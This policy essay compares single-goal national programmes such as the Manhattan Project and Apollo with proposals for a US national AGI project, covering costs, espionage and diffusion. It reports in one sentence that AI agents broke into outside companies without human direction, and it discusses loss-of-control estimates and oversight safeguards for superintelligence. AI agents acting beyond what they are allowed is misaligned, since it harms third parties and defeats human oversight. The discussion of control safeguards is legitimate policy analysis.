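# Single-goal national technology programmes: speed, breadth of capability and safety review

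## What single-goal national programmes are, and why AI has raised the question

A single-goal national technology programme is a state-directed effort that gives one technical objective first claim on money, people and materials, usually with a deadline. The best-known examples are American: the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War; Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969; and Operation Warp Speed, which funded and accelerated work on COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. The Soviet Union also ran one after Hiroshima to build its own atomic bomb. Since late 2024, people in and around the US government have argued over whether to set up a similar programme for advanced AI. The proposed goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

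### What counts as a single-goal programme

A single-goal national programme has one stated objective, a central authority, legal or budgetary priority over other work, and a deadline. Real programmes fit this description to varying degrees.

The Manhattan Project's objective was a working atomic bomb. The US Army Corps of Engineers had authority over the project, with General Leslie Groves in charge. The project had close to absolute priority. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for the Congressional Research Service, recounts that by February 1944 congressional leaders had let the War Department spend more or less without limit while knowing almost nothing about the work. There was no fixed deadline, only the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

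Apollo had a much clearer deadline, since President Kennedy asked in 1961 for a landing before the decade was out. Warp Speed aimed for 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021. The Soviet bomb project had the most extreme priority. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* how Stalin's decree turned a small laboratory effort into a crash programme under a nine-member special committee. Internal documents called the bomb "Problem Number One", and Stalin told the scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people.

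A national technology programme can spend heavily without being a single-goal programme. According to Stine, US federal research on energy technology cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over the 35 years after the 1973 oil embargo, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo. But the energy research had at least three goals, which sometimes conflicted: a variety of sources and technologies, commercial viability, and environmental protection. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas the new energy technology could succeed only if private buyers wanted it.

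### One goal, one route, one organisation

Debate about these programmes often confuses the goal, the technical route and the organisation. The goal is the result the state wants. A technical route is a particular way of reaching it, such as one method of enriching uranium. An organisation is a body that does the work. A government can fix the goal and leave the routes and organisations open, as the United States roughly did in the Manhattan Project.

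The Manhattan Project used parallel approaches, which means pursuing several technical routes to the same goal at once and choosing among them or combining them later. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down about $1.89 billion of spending to the end of 1945. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project enriched uranium by three physical methods: a gaseous diffusion plant for $512 million, an electromagnetic plant for $478 million and a small thermal diffusion plant for $16 million. Another $390 million went to Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, a different bomb fuel. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but hardly used the product. Los Alamos, the laboratory most people associate with the project, accounted for 4 per cent of the spending. The project was also not a single organisation in any simple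 sense, because industrial firms such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract to the Army.

Some people who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" mean a merger of the AI companies, or something near it. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, take the phrase to imply three things: the US government starts the project, the project pools the private sector's AI resources, and investment in computing reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Pooling resources is a choice about organisation, and a project can have a single goal without it. A single goal also doesn't require a bet on one kind of AI.

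### Four programmes compared

| Programme | Goal | Dates | Cost (dollars of the time) | Peak share of US GDP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb, before Germany had one | 1942–46 | About $2.2 billion | 0.4% | First test July 1945; two bombs used on Japan that August |
| Soviet bomb project | A bomb to match the American one | Small project from 1942; crash programme from August 1945 | Over 600,000 people involved (1951 figure) | Does not apply | First test August 1949 |
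| Apollo | Land people on the Moon and return them safely | 1960–73 | $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion | 0.4% (about 0.8% for all of NASA) | First landing July 1969; six landings in all |
| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | 2020–21 | About $18 billion by late 2020 | About 0.1% | First vaccines authorised December 2020; deliveries well behind target in January |

Only the Manhattan Project and Apollo figures are final costs, and early estimates could be far off. Stine puts the first estimate for the Manhattan Project at about $148 million, to be spent by 1944. The actual cost was about fifteen times that.

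Arguments about AI often cite Apollo's share of GDP as 0.4 or 0.8 per cent, usually without explaining the difference. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Stine's 0.4 per cent is for Apollo alone in 1966, its most expensive year, while Berg and Ho's 0.8 per cent is for all of NASA, which was also flying other missions. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Stine gives Apollo $3.0 billion of a NASA total of $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put all of NASA at about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Shares of the federal budget imply a higher NASA total. Stine's report gives 2.2 per cent for Apollo, and Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)* gives roughly 4.4 per cent for NASA, which together imply a total of nearly $6 billion. Stine's $4.5 billion probably leaves out salaries and buildings.

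The same problem affects the total cost. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts direct project costs at $20.6 billion, close to Stine's $19.4 billion. Adding ground facilities, salaries and overhead brings the total to $25.8 billion, and including the related Gemini flights and robotic lunar probes brings it to $28 billion.

The choice of figure matters when someone converts it into an AI budget. Berg and Ho estimate that 0.4 per cent of US GDP was about $122 billion in 2025, and 0.8 per cent about $244 billion. These are peak-year shares, but some writers treat them as a yearly norm. For example, Chessen and Martell (2025) write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that both programmes consumed about 0.4 per cent annually.

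Stine dates the peak of Manhattan Project spending to 1946, but a graph of monthly expenses that the Veterans Breakfast Club reproduces shows it around 1944. Stine puts the peak at 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, which is consistent only if federal spending was around 40 per cent of GDP. Federal spending was that high during the war but not in 1946, so Stine's percentages are probably right and the date wrong.

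### What such a programme trades

Three things are at stake when a state concentrates in this way.

Speed is the time from the decision to a working result. Besides trying several approaches in parallel, a programme can save time through concurrency, which means starting a later stage, such as building the factory, before finishing an earlier one, such as the research.

Diversified capability is strength across several methods, fields and uses. It differs from parallel approaches, which are several routes to the same goal, such as three ways of enriching uranium for a bomb. A programme can pursue many parallel approaches and leave the country no stronger at anything else. It can also leave the country weaker, through displacement or lock-in. Displacement occurs when other work is lost because the programme took the people, money, materials or attention that the work needed. Lock-in occurs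 when an early design persists because later investment grew up around it, even where another design might have served better.

Safety review here means the examination of a project's dangers by people who can delay, change or stop it. The power to stop the project distinguishes review from advice. A scientist's memo raising concerns is only advice, however good, if nobody has to answer it.

### How frontier AI gets made, and who makes it

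Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with several billion or more adjustable numbers. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it further on human judgements of its answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. After testing, the company releases the model to customers or uses it internally. Part of the work is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out what training has produced.

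The main physical input is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Berg and Ho estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 3 (early 2025) about 4 × 10²⁶, a twentyfold rise in two years. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take about four months to perform 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

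Private firms do nearly all of this, which is the economic historian Adam Tooze's main objection to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, describes AI as a product of the private sector that grew out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Cash-rich technology companies paid for it at first, and Wall Street began funding it as the race grew more expensive. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was almost purely state industrial policy.

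In mid-2025 Berg and Ho valued the hardware in the United States suitable for AI training at about $99 billion. Extending the existing trend, they expected costs to average about $230 billion a year over the following years. That would be nearly NASA's peak share of the economy, spent privately and without a national project. Groves had to create an industry, but a government that starts an AI programme now will find one already running at roughly Apollo's scale.

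AI is also less clearly a single goal than a bomb is. The same model can write software and answer medical questions, so a programme for AGI would have one objective that covers many uses. This might not give a country diversified capability, since all those uses could still depend on one technical method and a few suppliers.

### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put the idea on the official agenda on 19 November 2024. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve members voted for the report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and the commission can recommend but not legislate.

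The Commission also recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating". This is the top grade in the system that ranks defence orders, and it obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

The recommendation has two of the four features of a single-goal programme, an objective and priority. It has no deadline and no central authority beyond the executive branch as a whole. It also leaves the technical route open and does not mention safety review. It defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second requirement is closer to superintelligence, which usually means AI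 far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described the political background to their proposal as a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China and little appetite in Washington for regulating the industry. The same month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". By autumn 2026 the comparison was widespread. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, applied it to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and Tooze called the nuclear arms race the most common historical analogy for AI. Gibbons and Tooze were both criticising the comparison.

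Some people who want a large national effort also dislike the Manhattan Project as a model. Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Defense Department's chief AI officer, prefer the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian rather than secret and military. Their version would fund alternative technical approaches, safety research and the spread of AI through the economy, so it would hardly be a single-goal programme.

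### Where the positions part

Broadly, one camp wants the state to concentrate on a single AI goal, another wants it to support a wide range of methods and uses, and a third wants safety review in place before anyone speeds up development. They disagree partly about values, but much of the dispute is over three questions of fact.

How much a national AI programme would add depends on why the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes were fast. A government could again supply a single goal and legal priority, if those were the cause. But if the speed came from money, parallel approaches and science that was already mature, the AI companies may have most of these already, and a national programme would add less than its supporters expect.

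Chips, electricity and skilled researchers are limited, so a programme with first claim on them leaves less for others. The loss to the country depends on what others would have done with these resources and on whether the programme's favoured method turns out to be the right one.

Another open question is whether safety review would survive in a single-goal programme. A government can inspect and halt work, which no company can do to its rivals. But in a race the government would also be the customer, and the officials with the authority to stop the work would answer to the people who had promised to finish it.

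## The case for concentrating national effort on one AI goal

People who want a single national AI project mostly start from security. They think AI is becoming a weapon, or something with the consequences of one, and that no sensible government would leave it to private companies. The argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI may decide which states hold military and economic power.
2. A rival state, in practice China, may get there first.
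3. Private laboratories cannot protect their models from another state's spies.
4. Only a state can command enough electricity, chips and security for the work.
5. So the state should lead one project.

The last step, the conclusion, assumes that the government can run the project and is fit to control what it produces. The first four steps don't establish this, and some people who accept them hesitate at this one.

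### AI as a weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, a charge he contests. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months could decide a war. He considered it radical to leave things as they are, because a company that built superintelligence would hold something like a private nuclear arsenal. He argued that courts, laws and military norms have restrained American governments for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures at AI companies failed their first test.

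Under what Aschenbrenner called "The Project", the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Companies could sell civilian products once the dangerous period had passed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner himself compares it to the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

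The value of a lead of a few months depends on how quickly others catch up. Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall a couple of years behind. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a blog post grading eight of his main predictions, marks this one as the only clear miss. If followers stay a few months behind, the leader has only those months to turn a better model into a lasting advantage. The benefit of those months may compound, because the leader also uses its better model for research, including research on the next model. But that depends on how fast factories and armies can put what a model produces to use, and there is little evidence on that yet.

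Investment figures weaken the case for fearing that China will win. According to Brookings, private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. China could close the gap through theft without this spending, which is why the argument relies so heavily on espionage.

### What Gladstone AI found

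The largest collection of testimony on espionage is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the firm Gladstone AI. It draws on more than 100 interviews over twelve months with people including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and executives, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. A researcher at one of them described a running joke that the lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, since China was probably spying on all its work.

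A spy would most want the model's weights, the numbers set by training, because whoever copies them has the model. But Harris and Harris also worried about sabotage. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility. The centre's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Fixing this weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but others would take years to remove because many of the transformers, generators and cooling parts come from China.

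Most of the witnesses are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted much of the text, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims. The public cases they cite, such as a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that spying happens and sometimes works, but not that China has infiltrated every laboratory.

It isn't obvious that the government should start a national AI project. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to help the laboratories with security whether or not it does. A project would also give adversaries a single target, and they expect its data centre to attract sabotage. Spreading the work over several sites wouldn't solve this, since intelligence specialists told them the links between sites would be too vulnerable. The project's electricity use would be impossible to hide, so China would know about the project from the start and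 would probably speed up its own work. Harris and Harris reply that China is already racing, and that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same response.

The claim that only a state has the means has become less convincing as far as money is concerned. Harris and Harris doubted that the government could pay for everything, because the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Brookings puts the 2026 figure for five American companies at over $700 billion. A state still has intelligence agencies, the power to vet and monitor staff, and armed protection for buildings. These are good reasons for the government to guard the work, but weaker reasons for it to manage the research. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including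 some inside government, thought it would manage the research badly. Harris and Harris propose a public-private partnership, with the Department of Energy as the most likely supervisor and private investors still earning returns.

### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to control superintelligence because they have controlled nuclear weapons. But as Gibbons points out, the president alone can decide to launch them. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Copying the nuclear chain of command could therefore move decisions about superintelligence from one chief executive to one politician.

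Harris and Harris are more worried about this than Aschenbrenner. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could gain more power than any leader in history, and that the usual checks on power fail once someone controls a superintelligence. They would require several leaders, each answerable for a different part of the project, to sign off on major decisions. A full-time official for AI control would have some authority over development and report directly to the project's leadership. The oversight team would talk to researchers without going through managers, and the project would have to be able to halt if its security or control failed. These safeguards would have to be in place before they were needed, since the people in charge might not accept them afterwards.

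Harris and Harris also admit that superintelligence may not be controllable. The alignment researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control at 10 to 80 per cent, and rarely lower. These estimates come from conversations with only 12 current or former laboratory researchers, so they are better evidence of the mood inside the companies than of the actual risk. Harris and Harris are still optimistic that control can be solved well enough for the project's purposes, but they want intelligence on China to be good enough that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence. The military argument holds only if their optimism is justified, because a weapon that nobody can direct gives its owner no advantage.

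### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. Much of what he expected to happen before the project has happened. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that credits him with several correct forecasts, including that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defence budget and that Chinese spies would target AI companies.

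He also thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, would push the government to act. Something close to this example happened in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into outside companies without human direction. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), the reaction was a White House accord in which developers agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories. Several developers have also committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission. A month before the hacking, the government had used export controls to force Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, off the market.

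The government has become heavily involved in AI, roughly when Aschenbrenner said it would. It hasn't merged the laboratories or moved their researchers to a secure site. It could still do so within his forecast period, which runs to 2028, but it has now had the kind of shock he described and responded with less drastic measures.

Industry leaders disagree about how likely nationalisation of AI is. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But Futurism quotes him as thinking nationalisation is not very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, predicted full nationalisation within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

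Aschenbrenner has kept to his dates for AGI. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* summarises a November 2026 letter to his investors that puts it around 2027 or 2028. His hedge fund, which bets on these forecasts, lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Even if he is right about the technology, his forecast of how governments will organise it is still in doubt.

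### One project as the safer option

Another argument for centralising AI, which doesn't depend on rivalry with China, is that it would end the arms race between AI companies. Samuel Hammond made this argument in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, May 2023). He wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, tell its officials their plans in confidence, and work together on safety.

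Most commercial work would continue unchanged. Companies building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. The venture would also let academics study how large models work internally, and give the government its own computing capacity, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

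Hammond's project would deliberately build models more powerful than companies could yet afford, including dangerous ones, so that researchers could study them years early and in a contained setting. Hammond didn't want to slow AI down, but if alignment turned out to be as hard as the pessimists think, the government would have solid grounds for stopping. When Hammond wrote this, GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, and a few billion dollars could have put the project well ahead of companies. Companies now spend so much that the same amount would gain very little, but the proposal to make rivals cooperate doesn't depend on those costs.

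Aschenbrenner adds that one project could choose its pace. A company that pauses to fix a safety problem loses ground to its competitors, but a merged project with a lead over China could give up some of that lead to work on safety. This requires a real lead and leaders willing to give part of it up. His own example shows how hard that could be. The project's alignment tests look ambiguous, and its leaders are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Merging the companies ends the commercial race but not the race with China, which was the reason for the project.

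Companies may also be able to ease the commercial race without a merger. After the July hacking, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of several rival companies backed the call within days. According to Townhall, the industry also petitioned for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. If this law is stopping the companies from slowing down together, Congress could change it without creating a national project.

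### A Warp Speed for AI

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, thinks a new Manhattan Project is not feasible and proposes something closer to Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), he suggests that the government set a clear target with tests for reaching it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing and protect the work from spies. The target would be an AI system that can do research and compress ten years of progress into one. Private companies would still do most of the research.

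Laye drew on a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. The participants were sceptical that the government could manage development directly, because the talent is specialised, dispersed and mostly in private companies, but they saw a clear role for government in security. Eleven people's forecasts can't establish whether a larger project is feasible, though they agree with what Gladstone AI's specialists said. There is less evidence for Laye's certainty that coordination would deliver the automated researcher within a year. Warp Speed bought vaccines that companies might not otherwise have risked making in advance, but AI companies already have customers and investors, so it is less clear what a government order would add.

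### A project for middle powers

In June 2026 Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applied the argument to countries that rely on the United States. He was responding to the Fable 5 shutdown, which cut off America's allies without anyone in Washington seriously considering them. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) reasons that if frontier AI decides economic and military power, and the United States is too volatile to rely on, then a country without its own frontier model is vulnerable to those that have one. No middle power could afford to build one alone. Leicht's likely coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later.

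In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht put the cost at about $500 billion over four years, and doubted that any treasury would pay its share today. That comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026, although much of their spending goes to serving customers rather than training new models. He also concluded that a cheaper model a few months behind the frontier wouldn't be enough if the danger lies in those months.

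Leicht, unusually, counts himself among the sceptics of his own premises, and says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work. In the interview he noted that the Fable shutdown had left American customers without the model too, so Washington wasn't favouring its own market. His *Import Imperatives* recommends that countries build some weaker models of their own and secure several foreign sources of frontier AI. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj would first have the allies pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and bargain for access. If either approach works, the coalition does not need its own project.

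### Calls for public ownership

Several people called for public ownership of AI companies in 2026, often for reasons unrelated to China. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay each American more than $1,000 a year, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Sanders also wants the public to have a say over the technology. The bill has virtually no chance of passing, and it wouldn't merge the companies or give them a common goal.

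President Trump has also floated public stakes, as a "partnership with the American public". Meyerson (2026), a democratic socialist, distinguishes Trump's reasons from Senator Sanders's and groups the idea with the stakes Trump has already taken in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) base their case on the companies' history. Both companies were founded on a promise to serve humanity, and they argue that market incentives then captured them.

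Spencer Ackerman (2026) comes closest to the security argument in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. He also wonders whether the industry's talk of extinction is partly a way to inflate share prices, but he distrusts the owners either way, so his case for nationalising doesn't depend on the answer.

Critics on the right and left object to different things. Michael Bloomberg warned in a column reported by Fortune (2026) that a government with shares in AI companies would want profits from the firms it regulates. The R Street Institute expects central control to suppress the rivalry that produced today's leading companies, some of which were unknown a few years ago. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) starts from the view that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that a change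 of owner wouldn't alter this.

The proposals rest on different parts of the original argument:

| Proposal | AI decides power | A rival may win | Companies can't stop spies | Only a state has the means | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing institutions can restrain whoever runs it |
| Harris and Harris's partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes | For security and oversight | Superintelligence is controllable |
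| Hammond's safety project | No, only that it is dangerous | No | No | For compulsion and containment | Officials can judge which work is risky |
| Laye's Warp Speed | Largely | Yes | Yes | For coordination and security | The government can define the target |
| Leicht's coalition | Yes | Yes, including the United States | No | Yes, for money | The allies stay together under US pressure |
| Senator Sanders's fund | No, only that it is very profitable | No | No | No | The public deserves the gains and a say |
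| Ackerman's nationalisation | No | No | No | No | The state would be a better owner |

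## The case for a broad range of methods and uses

People who oppose a single national AI goal tend to mix three arguments. Some argue that a state should fund several technical routes to AGI because nobody knows which one leads there. Others think a country gains more from spreading AI through its economy than from building the best model. A third group wants many independent developers, who can correct each other's mistakes and stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. A country can have one kind of breadth without the others. For example, the United States has several competing developers, but they mostly build the same kind of model, which hospitals, banks and car factories can all use.

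### Several routes to AGI

That kind of model is the large language model (LLM), which learns mainly from text. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls American research on general AI a "monoculture" built around LLMs. Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, is lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He and his colleagues fear that LLMs will stall short of AGI and that Western companies will have nothing else ready. China spends heavily on LLMs too, but its government also funds other routes.

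The Chinese critics quoted include the heads of several leading institutes, who don't all agree. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks LLMs are a dead end and compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, expects larger models to keep improving for a long time but doubts that size alone will produce AGI. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says LLMs use computation inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says they reason poorly and don't know when they are wrong.

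The alternatives fall roughly into these groups:

- Brain-inspired systems copy features of the brain that LLMs leave out. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works with "spiking" networks, whose artificial neurons fire in pulses, so that timing matters.
- Embodied systems put AI into a robot, a vehicle or a realistic simulation, where it learns from the results of its own actions.
- Hybrid systems join unlike parts. Zhang would combine LLMs with explicit models of physics and structured stores of facts, and other researchers want to link AI to human brains through brain-computer interfaces.

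Embodied AI has strong state support in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Beijing city plan for 2025 to 2027 that aims to deploy some 10,000 robots and build an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that state-backed institutes are connecting AI to Wuhan's industry and building a "social simulator", a virtual society with millions of inhabitants. The developers want it to help officials govern, and they expect the AI to become more general as it learns from city life.

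This is good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists want alternatives, but it doesn't establish how much China spends on them compared with LLMs. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 papers and cited 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses of LLMs. Judging by their titles, several of the 24 are about improving LLMs, not replacing them. The technical part of Beijing's 2023 plan for general AI had four items on large models and one on new paths. The government also has a political motive for supporting alternatives, because LLMs are hard to censor and Zhu promises systems that act on built-in values. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the alternatives work. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that embodied research may lead only to better robots.

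They also compare the situation to solar power, where early state backing helped China reach at least 75 per cent of world panel production. But solar panels already worked when China decided to back them, whereas nobody knows which alternative route to AGI will work, if any does. AlphaGo, the first neural network to beat human champions at Go, is a better example. It combined a network modelled on the brain's sensory system with reinforcement learning, which is modelled on how animals and people learn from reward. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train LLMs, so research outside the main approach can be useful even if it never replaces that approach.

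Supporters of concentration have a good reply if the race has a threshold, for example if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting military advantage. Every chip and researcher assigned to a less promising route would then delay the most promising one, and a country that spread its effort thinly would come second on all of them. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, denies that AI has any such threshold, but offers little evidence beyond the narrow gap between American and Chinese models.

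Even with a threshold, the reply works only if LLMs are the right route. If they aren't, the country that concentrated on them loses the race. Research into alternatives would also cost little by comparison. A $7 billion programme would be about 1 per cent of what five big American companies plan to spend on infrastructure in 2026, and would hardly slow them down unless it hired away their best people. The trade-off becomes serious only once an alternative needs computing on the scale of a frontier LLM, and by then it should have produced results that justify the expense.

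### Spreading AI through the economy

The argument about uses comes mainly from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, meaning that many industries can use it for many purposes. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more than invention in the rivalry between the United States and China. He bases this on three industrial revolutions. According to UBS's summary, Britain led in steam power but later lost its dominance to the United States and Germany, and the United States afterwards pulled ahead of Japan by spreading computing more widely.

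The theory directly affects how a government spends its money. A country that wants to be first might fund advanced research and a small pool of top experts, Ding told Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. One that wants diffusion trains many more ordinary engineers and builds links between universities and industry so that knowledge moves quickly.

Ding has been doubtful about China, though people often cite this theory as a reason to admire its approach to AI. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to weak adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. ChinaTalk's *Jeff Ding on US vs China AI* quotes his general conclusion that a rising power that is good at inventing technology but bad at spreading its use is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest.

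The adoption figures don't settle whether China or the United States is ahead. A government-controlled Chinese agency counted more than 600 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026). CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 per cent in the United States. That comes to about 150 million Chinese users, a quarter of the agency's count. Children and pensioners can't account for a gap that large, so the two figures probably measure different things.

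Whether AI makes organisations work better matters more for Ding's purposes. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an essay in the American journal of that name, gives the United States the advantage here. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing. Some small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek's model found they had no systems for collecting the data it needed, and many hospitals still keep patient records on paper.

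In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan is more impressed by China. He sees its companies competing in efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies concentrate on AGI. To improve efficiency, Chinese companies have redesigned models to need less computing and stored their internal numbers less precisely, which saves memory. To encourage adoption, they give models away and sell services around them, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face. They are also putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots faster than most American firms.

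Chan partly attributes this to necessity. American export controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese companies from matching American computing power, so they have to look for advantages elsewhere. He also grants that some of their efficiency may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires somebody else to have built the stronger model first. China's example is therefore weak evidence for what a country with plenty of chips should do, although Chan still worries that the United States is making "a giant, risky bet on AGI".

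A country needs trained people and working institutions in place before new discoveries arrive if it is to use those discoveries quickly. The obvious objection to Ding is that diffusion can follow invention. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead and the country's computing capacity at about seven times China's. On this view, the United States should secure AGI first and spread it afterwards. Foreign Affairs calls a lead at the frontier "essential but insufficient", because new discoveries soon reach rivals, and wants the government to be ready to turn them into military and economic strength in the short time before that happens.

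A more radical reply is that AGI would break the historical pattern. Electricity spread slowly partly because engineers had to redesign factories around it. AGI could, by definition, do most of the thinking in that kind of work itself. This would shorten diffusion, perhaps a great deal, but a hospital with paper records would still have to digitise them and get permission to use them. Ding's theory rests on a few cases in which people did all the adapting, so we can't infer from it how much of the delay would remain.

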